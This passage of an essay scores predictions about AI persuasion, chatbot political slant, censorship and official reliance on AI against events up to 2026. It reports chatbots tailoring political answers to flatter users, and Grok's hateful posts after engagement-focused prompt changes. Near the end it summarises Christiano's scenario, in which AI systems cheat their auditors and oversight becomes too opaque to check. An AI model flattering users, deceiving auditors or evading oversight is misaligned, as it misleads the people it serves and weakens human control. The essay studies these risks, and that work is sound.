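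In Kokotajlo's story, companies make their chatbots repeat a party line consistently, and users gradually adopt it. A chatbot that gives conservative answers to conservative users does nearly the opposite, and is much closer to the central scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion*, where assistants learn to argue for whatever the user already believes.

It also counts against claim 12, that chatbots can discuss politics consistently and at length. The *Post* found the models fairly consistent when it repeated a short question. But the test for the claim requires them to keep their positions when the wording changes, and a single phrase about the user reversed many answers. None of these studies tested long conversations. The claim gets a 1.

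### Chatbots from rival territories

In the story, chatbots from China, Russia and the Western right have distinct political views but are generally less advanced. The *Post*'s results contradict the claim about political views for most subjects. DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which China uses, and leaned left nearly as often as OpenAI's. Gab says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

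*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using two standard surveys of moral and social values. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference. One plausible explanation, which a Chinese developer gave Collier, is that models everywhere learn from much the same text and the party's influence is a crude layer on top.

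That layer matters most on subjects the party cares about. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. The center is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but the finding fits China's published rules for chatbots. A quiz about American taxes and healthcare would not detect this kind of slant.

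Grok's answers partly support the story's account of the Western right. Grok produced more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test, although it still presented only the left's arguments more often than it presented only the right's. Russia has its own chatbots, such as GigaChat from the bank Sber, but none of these studies included one. Claim 14 gets a 1 because rival chatbots differ on some subjects but agree on far more than Kokotajlo expected.

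He was partly right that they would be less advanced. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that the chatbots on conservative social networks performed unevenly. But Chinese models are good enough that Velez and colleagues ran their American research chatbot mainly on DeepSeek.

### The correction loop

In Kokotajlo's story, a chatbot acquires its party line through a repeated cycle of offensive answer, public outcry, retraining and new, acceptable answer.

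Grok went through this cycle twice in 2025. On 14 May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that made Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

The July episode was worse. A few days before it, Musk had announced that an update had significantly improved Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Late on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that runs Grok's account on X (formerly Twitter). xAI said in a statement, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, that this had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler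 and called itself MechaHitler. xAI took it offline and deleted many of the posts.

To find the cause, xAI removed instructions from the prompt one at a time and watched how Grok's behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages xAI blamed. In them, xAI had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these instructions together caused Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hatred already in the thread.

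The faulty update was active for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt. The company said the fault was independent of the language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is accurate, xAI completed the whole cycle without retraining the model. Kokotajlo predicted the sequence correctly but expected a slower and deeper repair. Changing a prompt is quick and easy, and so is reversing the change.

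xAI's explanation calls for caution because a company would rather blame stray code than its own model. The Decoder instead blames xAI for deliberately neglecting safety guidelines, while users prompted Grok to make such statements. Both accounts can be partly true, because a model with stronger safety training might have ignored the old instructions.

The last step, the new and acceptable answer, is only partly visible. Grok stopped praising Hitler, but its general outlook changed much less than Musk wanted. That July, he complained that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Eleven months later, 40 percent of Grok's answers in the *Post*'s test still gave only the left's arguments. On transgender rights, however, it gave only the right's, which matched Musk's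 public position. The Decoder suspects that someone intervened on that subject, which is plausible, though one answer is weak evidence.

So Grok's left-leaning answers on taxes, for example, are probably a slant that nobody at xAI wanted, while its answers about South Africa in May came from an instruction to take a particular position. Neither shows that xAI trained Grok to change users' political views. Kokotajlo himself told Collier that making Grok talk about white genocide was far too clumsy a way to win votes.

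Google is the second company that claim 13 requires. In February 2024, an Indian minister complained about Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Google said it had quickly addressed the problem. The same month, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. The claim gets a 2, but it wasn't a difficult prediction because, as Barnes noted in 2021, Microsoft's XiaoBing and another Chinese chatbot, BabyQ, had already gone offline for modification in 2017 after criticising the Communist Party.

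### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In the story, the pressure on companies comes from offended users and rival political groups. Since July 2025, it has also come from the US government, which is a very large customer. President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so the order seems to allow a slant that the company discloses.

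The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though the memo encourages agencies to follow them there. The rules expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

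Agencies have since applied the rules with varying strictness. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter with the same title that made a neutrality clause mandatory in its AI contracts, except those for running its laboratories and other sites. It also called for independent testing, including comparisons of answers to paired prompts.

After companies objected, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, weakened the duty it planned to place on AI vendors but kept at least as much power over them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report from Taiwan. The October clause, described in Will's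 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem.

Later that month, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory and sent them model contract language they could adapt.

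The order has had little visible effect on what chatbots tell the public. The *Post* ran its test eleven months after Trump signed the order, and Brookings found that only Grok had changed significantly with Washington's politics. The order covers only what agencies buy, so a company could sell them a more neutral version and leave the public one unchanged. Even so, a firm that wants federal contracts now has a strong reason to avoid being caught training a chatbot to win people over to the left.

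### Have companies trained chatbots to convert people?

Claim 11 is about companies rewarding chatbots for bringing users round to "better views". No document or employee has confirmed this for any widely used chatbot. The closest evidence is hearsay about a different reward. Someone at OpenAI told Kokotajlo that the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. That training would probably teach a chatbot to agree with its users, since people who enjoy a conversation come back.

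None of the slant tests could settle the question, because a discreet company would avoid making its chatbot's answers obviously different. An investigator would have to study the effect on users. Kokotajlo doubts it happened because no whistleblower has come forward and companies seem to be hedging between the parties. The claim can't be scored, since a small team could have done this in private.

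Claim 15, that some chief executives try to stop their chatbots from encouraging higher taxes or heavier regulation, is also unscoreable. If OpenAI's leadership tried, it had failed by June 2026, when GPT-5.5 told the *Post* that the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. But the executives in the story sometimes fail too, so a failure doesn't refute the claim. Many employees in the story also oppose them, and a dispute that large would probably have leaked. A quiet request to a few engineers might not have leaked, and it would be enough to satisfy the claim.

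### Barnes's rules for chatbots

Barnes expected governments to shape chatbots mainly through rules. In her central five-year scenario, states mostly keep chatbots from expressing opinions on controversial issues. China comes closest to this. Since August 2023, its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions on forbidden subjects. But it may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics. The prediction gets a 1 because China forbids some subjects and requires acceptable answers on others.

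In her optimistic scenario, companies merely add filters to stop their chatbots from saying anything too bad about the party. That detail fits at least as well, since the Chinese developer described much the same approach to Collier.

Her central scenario also has Western governments requiring assistants to pass on official information about elections and voting. Such a law would be public, and none is known, so this is a miss. Some companies have done it voluntarily. In 2024, for example, OpenAI had ChatGPT send Americans who asked where to vote to an official website. Chatbot users did need better information. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test of four leading chatbots in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error.

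Barnes's prediction that China might prohibit romantic chatbots was also a miss. Barnes reasoned that China already restricted video games and censored media that offended traditional family values. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. These would require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a child could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. China would not need such rules if it had banned these chatbots, and no general ban is known to have followed.

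In the optimistic scenario, the law bars romantic chatbots from serving anyone under 18. In November 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, voluntarily stopped open-ended conversations for minors. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to take measures to avoid showing them sexually explicit material. Neither is a legal ban, so this gets a 1.

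### Scores for the chatbot claims

The total for the twenty claims excludes statements D to H. D is about how many people use chatbots, and E to H are Barnes's. She offered her scenarios as alternatives, so they could not all have come true.

| No. | Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots for bringing users round to "better views" | Unscoreable | A small team could have done this in private |
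| 12 | Chatbots can discuss politics consistently and at length | 1 | Answers are stable when repeated, but many reverse when the user claims to be a conservative |
| 13 | Companies adjust chatbots whose political answers cause offence | 2 | xAI and Google both did so after public complaints |
| 14 | Chatbots from rival territories give different political answers | 1 | Chinese models follow the party on some subjects, but lean left on American issues like most Western ones |
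| 15 | Some technology executives try to stop chatbots from encouraging higher taxes or heavier regulation | Unscoreable | Executives could have asked a few engineers privately |
| D | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and some ask about politics | 2 | The number of users is already higher |
| E | States keep chatbots off controversial topics | 1 | China forbids some subjects but requires answers on others |
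| F | Western governments require chatbots to give official election information | 0 | No such law is known |
| G | China prohibits romantic chatbots | 0 | China drafted rules for companion chatbots instead of banning them |
| H | The law bars romantic chatbots from serving minors | 1 | One large company excluded minors from open-ended chats, and California restricted what companion chatbots can do with them |

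## Whether the internet split into political territories

In *What 2026 looks like*, the rival chatbots are part of a larger division of the internet into territories. Kokotajlo expected this partly because large ideologies spread more easily than small ones, which has always been true. He also expected AI to contribute, because small companies would rent their censorship and propaganda models from large companies and inherit those companies' politics. Groups that objected would have to build their own, worse services.

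The internet could also split without AI's influence, since governments can block websites and billionaires can buy them. A split alone would therefore not show that AI caused it.

### More AI, fewer rules

Claim 16, that neural networks would scan posts for a growing list of offences by 2024, was an easy prediction because Facebook and YouTube were already scanning posts this way in 2021. Both then added offences to their lists. In September 2021, YouTube extended its ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to all approved vaccines. In July 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook, began removing more posts that used "Zionist" as a stand-in for Jews. The claim gets a 2.

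Twitter, by contrast, was already loosening its moderation. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, it stopped enforcing its rules on COVID misinformation and dropped its explicit ban on misgendering transgender people.

Meta changed course in January 2025, just after the claim's deadline. It replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users, loosened its hate speech rules, and limited automatic scanning to illegal content and serious violations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence. The estimate came from a campaign group that wanted stricter moderation, and it described what Meta might stop doing. But WIRED reported that Meta did remove about a third less content worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 than in the quarter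 before.

The reasons were mostly political. According to Fortune (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tied the decision to Donald Trump's election, which he called a "cultural tipping point". AI mattered mainly because it had worked badly. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had led to many mistakes, and noted reports that some of these involved heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

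A year later, in March 2026, Meta nonetheless announced that language models would do more of its moderation and outside contractors less, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). It also pledged to keep its rules the same, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. Kokotajlo had expected automation and the list of offences to grow together. At Meta, automation grew after the list had shrunk, because AI lowers the cost of enforcing rules without giving a company a reason to have them.

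AI can still widen censorship by accident. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the new systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. Meta replied that in tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since good results in English could improve the average even if moderation got worse in, say, Swahili.

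### What a hundredfold cut in cost would take

In his comment under *Risks from AI persuasion*, Kokotajlo imagined that by 2026 one human censor with AI assistants could do the work of hundreds or thousands. Meta's content moderation is the best public test of this prediction. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests by June 2026, and the company wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year.

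Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the reviews, and each AI review costs *m* times as much as a human one. The total cost then falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a × m).

Even if AI reviews were free, replacing half of the human reviews would only halve the cost, and replacing 90 percent would cut it tenfold. To cut it a hundredfold, AI would have to do at least 99 percent of the reviews.

The cost of a single review may well have fallen that far. If a moderator who earns $15 an hour spends 30 seconds on a post, the decision costs 12.5 cents. A small model priced at 10 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) could read 1,000 tokens for a hundredth of a cent, which is more than a thousand times cheaper. But if a company keeps people for the hard cases, their pay soon makes up nearly all of the cost.

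The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the motive, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

China may be closer to Kokotajlo's figure of a hundredfold cut, since a government willing to delete harmless posts needs fewer people to check the difficult ones. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to screen for politically sensitive subjects. The leak is good evidence that someone in China was building an AI censorship system, but it doesn't show how much money or labour the system saved. The claim gets a 0 because the best-documented case falls far short of a hundredfold cut.

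### Who decides what a rented model removes

Companies do use each other's models for moderation. Many websites have relied on Perspective, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. Meta used Google's Gemini before switching to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Kokotajlo was right that small companies would find it easier to start with a competitor's model, if one of the world's richest companies did.

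His prediction that the supplier's politics would come with the model was less accurate. In 2021, a moderation model usually learned one definition of an offence from labelled examples, so a website that used it had to accept that definition. A modern language model can follow a policy written by the customer.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It compared five ways of reordering or changing social media feeds. Two used Perspective's ready-made categories, such as insult, compassion and moral outrage. Another used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find posts that challenged political stereotypes, for example by showing a liberal who held a typically conservative view. The researchers chose that goal themselves and relied on OpenAI only for the model.

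Small companies no longer have to rent moderation models. In October 2025, OpenAI released free ones that anyone can download and use with their own rules.

Some political slant survives, as in Gab's left-leaning chatbot Arya, but nearly all models share that slant, so it makes rival services more alike. The idea that small companies inherit the politics of the models they use scores 1.

### Feeds that shape what people write

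In the story's 2024, newsfeeds also discourage users from writing hateful posts. A feed usually ranks posts by predicting what a user will do after seeing each one, then adding up the predictions:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(user does i after seeing the post),

where *i* might be a like or a reply and *w* is the value the company puts on it. Kokotajlo's version subtracts another term,

λ × P(user writes something censorable within 48 hours of seeing the post),

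where λ sets how much engagement the company will give up to prevent such posts.

This would probably work. In an earlier experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants' own posts became less toxic, but they also spent less time on the sites, which gives a company that sells advertising a good reason not to do it.

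The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave weight to likes, replies and reports, but not to what users might later write. Claim 17 would be true if even one other large platform used Kokotajlo's formula. Those platforms keep their formulas private, so the claim can't be scored.

### Feeds that shape what people think

The best evidence on claim 10, that most people adopt the opinions their part of the internet promotes, comes from an experiment on X reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The main results cover 4,965 people.

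The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. For people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

| Measure | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
| Holding a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 |

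An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. But people didn't switch parties or become more hostile to the opposing party.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users had followed conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept seeing their posts afterwards. That could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Researchers who measure only the effect of turning an algorithm off can miss its lasting influence.

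Even so, these effects are much smaller than those in the story. If about one person in 14 changed their answer, that could produce the largest of them. Years of exposure may change views more than seven weeks does, but if most people adopted the views their platform promoted, the many left-wing users who stayed on X should have moved right by now. The claim gets a 0.

Stray and colleagues found similarly small effects when they tried to make people less hostile. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the five alternative feeds narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The extension didn't work on phones, so a platform that made the same changes could have a larger effect.

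A feed's political slant also does not necessarily match its company's politics. Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. That was long before Musk took over, and Kokotajlo regarded technology companies in the years after 2016 as openly left-wing.

### Where Americans went

Some Americans moved to platforms that suited their politics. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two large national surveys and found that posting on Twitter had swung nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. Bluesky, where many of Musk's critics went, has a more politically uniform user base than older platforms typically had, according to Salloum, Iannucci and Quelle (2025) in *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform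 Analyses* (2026) cites research that found Gab to be a far-right echo chamber.

*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) attributes the division to people sorting themselves between platforms. Its data are posts that mention the election or politicians such as Trump and Harris, so they are better evidence about people who argue over politics than about everyone else. Salloum and colleagues found that even on Bluesky, only about 13 percent of posts were political.

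The partisan platforms are also small. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 84 percent of American adults said they used YouTube and 71 percent used Facebook, compared with 21 percent for X, 4 percent for Bluesky and 3 percent for Truth Social. Since the YouTube and Facebook shares add up to 155 percent, at least 55 percent of adults must use both. People on YouTube share one platform and one set of rules, even though they may see very different videos. Claim 19, that most people keep mostly to one internet territory, gets a 0.

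The filter bubbles didn't merge into a few big ones, either. Törnberg found that Americans used social media less in 2024 than in 2020 and that their use was more fragmented. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter declined, while TikTok and Reddit grew modestly.

Kokotajlo said much the same to Collier. He would have claimed success if the division between X and Bluesky had gone further, but plenty of leftists stayed on X. He also conceded that the separate platforms that appeared "didn't need the technological push". Musk bought Twitter, now X, with his own and other investors' money, and Trump founded Truth Social after Twitter and Facebook banned him.

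#### The closest thing to a Christian internet

Claim 18 requires one religious or conservative group to run at least three of four services: email, a social network, payments and a news aggregator. Gab, whose founder Andrew Torba promotes a "parallel Christian economy", comes closest. Besides its social network, it launched a news aggregator, Gab Trends, and in 2022 a payment service, GabPay.

That would be enough if all three services were still running in 2026, but there is little evidence that the payment service lasted or that many people used it. The claim gets a 1. Kokotajlo may have conceded this part of the story too readily.

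PayPal and several hosting companies dropped Gab in 2018, after one of its users murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Gab needed replacements because these companies refused to do business with it, not because their AI models would have imposed unwanted politics.

### The Russian and Chinese territories

The story's other two territories do exist. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, so its separate internet was well established when Kokotajlo wrote, and he forecast only that it would continue. Russia's internet changed more, as the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after invading Ukraine in 2022, and YouTube became very slow in Russia in 2024.

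In August 2025, Russia went on to restrict calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger from the Russian company VK. In February 2026, WhatsApp said the government had tried to block it completely to push people towards Max.

Both governments used law and network filtering. A 2019 Russian law made internet providers install equipment that lets the state slow down or block particular services. AI may help censors search what people post inside the territory, but people stay there because it is difficult to leave. In Kokotajlo's account, people conform without noticing the limits, but Russians who can no longer make WhatsApp calls do notice them.

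The prediction of separate Russian and Chinese territories gets a 2, or a 0 if AI must have caused them.

### Polarisation and gridlock

Claim 9 requires a clear rise since 2021 in at least two of three things: people hiding their opinions, posts removed by large platforms, and hostility between parties. Removals fell at Meta after January 2025, so the claim holds only if the other two both clearly rose. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings about their own party and the other one has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale over the past few decades. At that rate, it would have grown by about 3 points since 2021, which is too little to call a clear rise. The claim therefore gets a 0 even if more people now hide their opinions.

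Claim 20 is about gridlock, and there has been some. The US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, its longest shutdown ever, and the French parliament brought down two prime ministers in less than a year. But in 2025 Congress also passed a huge tax and spending law, Germany changed its constitution to borrow more for defence and infrastructure, and Britain passed major laws on renting and workers' rights.

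Ordinary political explanations fit these examples better than a shared effect of the internet does. Britain's government had a large majority and France's had none. No known research links a fall in the number of major laws passed to an online environment that AI has made worse, and the claim gets a 0.

### Scores for the platform claims

Statements I to L come from the story and from Kokotajlo's comment, and are excluded from the total for the twenty claims. In the fourth column, a claim gets credit only if AI also caused the outcome. This doesn't affect claim 16, which is already about AI, or claims that already have a 0. Among the claims that count towards the total, only claim 18 changes, which lowers the result from 3 out of 12 to 2 out of 12. A more lenient grader might give claim 19 a 1 because some partisans moved to separate platforms, but would have to remove that point in the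 fourth column.

| No. | Claim | Score | Score if AI must be the cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Conformism, censorship and polarisation are noticeably worse than in 2021 | 0 | 0 | Meta removed less, and hostility between parties has been rising too slowly |
| 10 | Most people adopt the opinions that their part of the internet promotes | 0 | 0 | X's algorithm shifted some opinions slightly, but not party loyalty |
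| 16 | Neural networks scan posts and memes for a growing list of offences | 2 | 2 | Meta and YouTube both did this before the end of 2024 |
| 17 | Newsfeeds steer users away from writing things that the platform would censor | Unscoreable | Unscoreable | Most platforms keep their ranking formulas private |
| 18 | A religious or conservative group builds its own set of internet services | 1 | 0 | Gab launched three of the four services, but they may not all have lasted |
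| 19 | Most people keep mostly to one internet territory | 0 | 0 | Most Americans use YouTube and Facebook, which serve both sides |
| 20 | Western governments are gridlocked because the online environment shapes their politicians | 0 | 0 | Several governments passed major laws, and no known research supports the cause |
| I | Many small filter bubbles merge into a few very large ones | 0 | 0 | Social media use became more fragmented |
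| J | Russia and China have their own internet territories | 2 | 0 | Both exist, but because of blocking |
| K | Small companies rent models from large ones and inherit their politics | 1 | 1 | Companies do use each other's models, but can apply their own rules |
| L | AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper | 0 | 0 | Meta had replaced only half of its human reviews by mid-2026 |

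## Whether officials came to rely on AI

Nobody in *What 2026 looks like* governs with the help of an AI adviser. Yet in August 2025 Sweden's prime minister said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and a year later the United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser for its cabinet. Christiano's story does include decision-makers who depend on machines, and it describes how they come to do so.

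### How dependence grows in Christiano's story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people come to rely on machines without setting out to give them control. Once they can no longer follow the machines' reasoning, they judge the machines by results, such as whether shareholders get paid or American cities survive in war games. Sometimes the machines cheat, as when a factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter despite having no revenue. People respond with penalties and extra monitoring, which work, but the monitoring soon becomes as hard to understand as the factories.

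By then, chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and they can discuss their own companies only with talking points from AI assistants. Regulation fails in some industries because the rules stay the same while companies work around them, in others because of corruption, and in others because regulators adopt policies pushed by lobbyists with AI tools. In defence, AI first helps the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Eventually, automated systems buy an army from fully automated contractors, and the army's own commanders can't understand it.

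In Christiano's scenario, governments can still shut everything down for a while, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. AI systems can show its leaders forecasts of this, which Christiano describes as good. Even so, the leaders are relying on AI to judge whether it is safe to stop depending on AI, and they are less and less able to check the answer. Investigators have a similar problem. Some AI auditors report that nothing is wrong, while more sceptical ones always find a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

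Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to get from a slightly weird world to runaway technological change, but he didn't say when that period would start. So the evidence can show only whether governments are moving in the direction he described.

### A ladder of reliance

Newspapers say a politician "relies on AI" both when a chatbot has tidied up a speech and when software picks the targets of an air strike. Reliance here means the degree to which an official's decision depends on AI output that the official does not check independently. The ladder below sorts uses of AI roughly by how much of a decision officials leave to it.

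| Rung | What the official does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Decides what to say and has AI put it into words | Drafts, edit histories or an admission |
| Looking things up | Asks AI for facts or explanations | Chat records, or errors typical of AI in published work |
| Asking for a recommendation | Asks AI what to do, or whether a plan is wise | Chat records or a public statement |
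| Following it unchecked | Does what AI recommends without an independent review | Records showing both that the decision matched the advice and that nobody checked it |
| Formal delegation | Gives an AI system the legal power to decide | A law, decree or contract, and decisions issued under it |

The ladder ranks officials by how much they rely on AI's judgment, not by how often they use it. A minister who has a chatbot polish forty letters a day is on the bottom rung, while an officer who approves one air strike because an AI system recommended it is near the top.

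Formal delegation can also involve less reliance on AI than the rung below it. A tax office that let software approve small refunds and audited a sample of them every month would rely on AI less than a minister who privately did whatever a chatbot recommended. However, only the tax office would have to publish anything about its use of AI.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, made his remark to the business newspaper *Dagens industri*. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes the questions he said he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The first is a request for facts, and the second is close to a request for a recommendation. Kristersson used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, and said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. His spokesman said that no security-sensitive information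 went into the chatbots and that the prime minister treated their answers as a rough guide.

PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* collected several Swedish commentators' objections to the prime minister's use of AI. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued that a leader who uses AI for simple things will gradually become overconfident in it. That may be right, but nobody has shown that it happened to the prime minister. Jakob Ohlsson, a consultant, was more worried about the information the prime minister was giving away, since an analyst could reconstruct a government's strategy from small clues in its questions. The writer Signe Krantz warned that chatbots tend to write what their users seem to want.

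Krantz's objection has the best experimental support. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots change their political answers to suit what they infer about the person asking, and a prime minister is easy to identify from his questions. Asking for the opposite view, as Kristersson did, is a sensible precaution against flattery. Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson had used the technology correctly.

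The British case is better documented, because *New Scientist* obtained some of the conversations under freedom of information law. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT to define terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion". According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, he also told it that he was secretary of state and asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. ChatGPT suggested *The Infinite Monkey Cage* and *The Naked Scientists*.

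The "policy advice" in the headline was ChatGPT's answer when Kyle asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reported that ChatGPT gave him a list of ten barriers. He had asked for an explanation rather than a policy, so most of his known use was looking things up. Only the podcast question asked for a recommendation, and little depended on the answer. The government said his use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely got from officials.

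These records are a small part of what ministers type into chatbots. Chris Stokel-Walker, the journalist whose request led to the *New Scientist* story, had asked for Kyle's full chat history. The government withheld some of the information in its February 2025 response, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). That spring it also refused a broader request, for any chatbot conversations that British ministers had held on official devices or accounts or as part of their work, according to the department's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025). British ministers could therefore rely on AI much more than Kyle's questions suggest without the public knowing.

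### The minister who decides nothing

Albania seemed to go straight to the highest level of reliance on AI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, as a member of his cabinet. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. Rama promised that this would make the tenders completely free of corruption.

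The presidential decree that appointed the government, however, made Rama himself responsible for Diella, which left a human in charge (Tirana Times, 2025). Diella was still the chatbot that had been guiding citizens through the government's online services since January 2025. Five months after the appointment, the computing expert Besmir Semanaj said there was no public evidence of a system that made decisions by itself (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). In the court case, Bisha was asking for €1 million, saying she had agreed to lend her face and voice to an assistant, not a minister.

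Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes. Diella's development was not one of the suspect contracts, but the case shows a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine, because dishonest people could set its criteria or choose its data. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders.

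The government has since described a more conventional project. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* that the target for bringing AI into public purchasing was autumn of the following year. Work on the new purchasing system was only about to begin when Rama presented it during budget talks. Diella would gather information about each company from more than 40 public registers and help with steps such as writing specifications and evaluating bids. Rama stressed that people would still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

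Rama still aims for a purchasing process run entirely through AI, according to a November headline in 24 Orë (*Rama*). For now, citizens use Diella to look things up, so its ministerial title is almost no evidence of how much Albania's government relies on AI.

### An adviser for every minister

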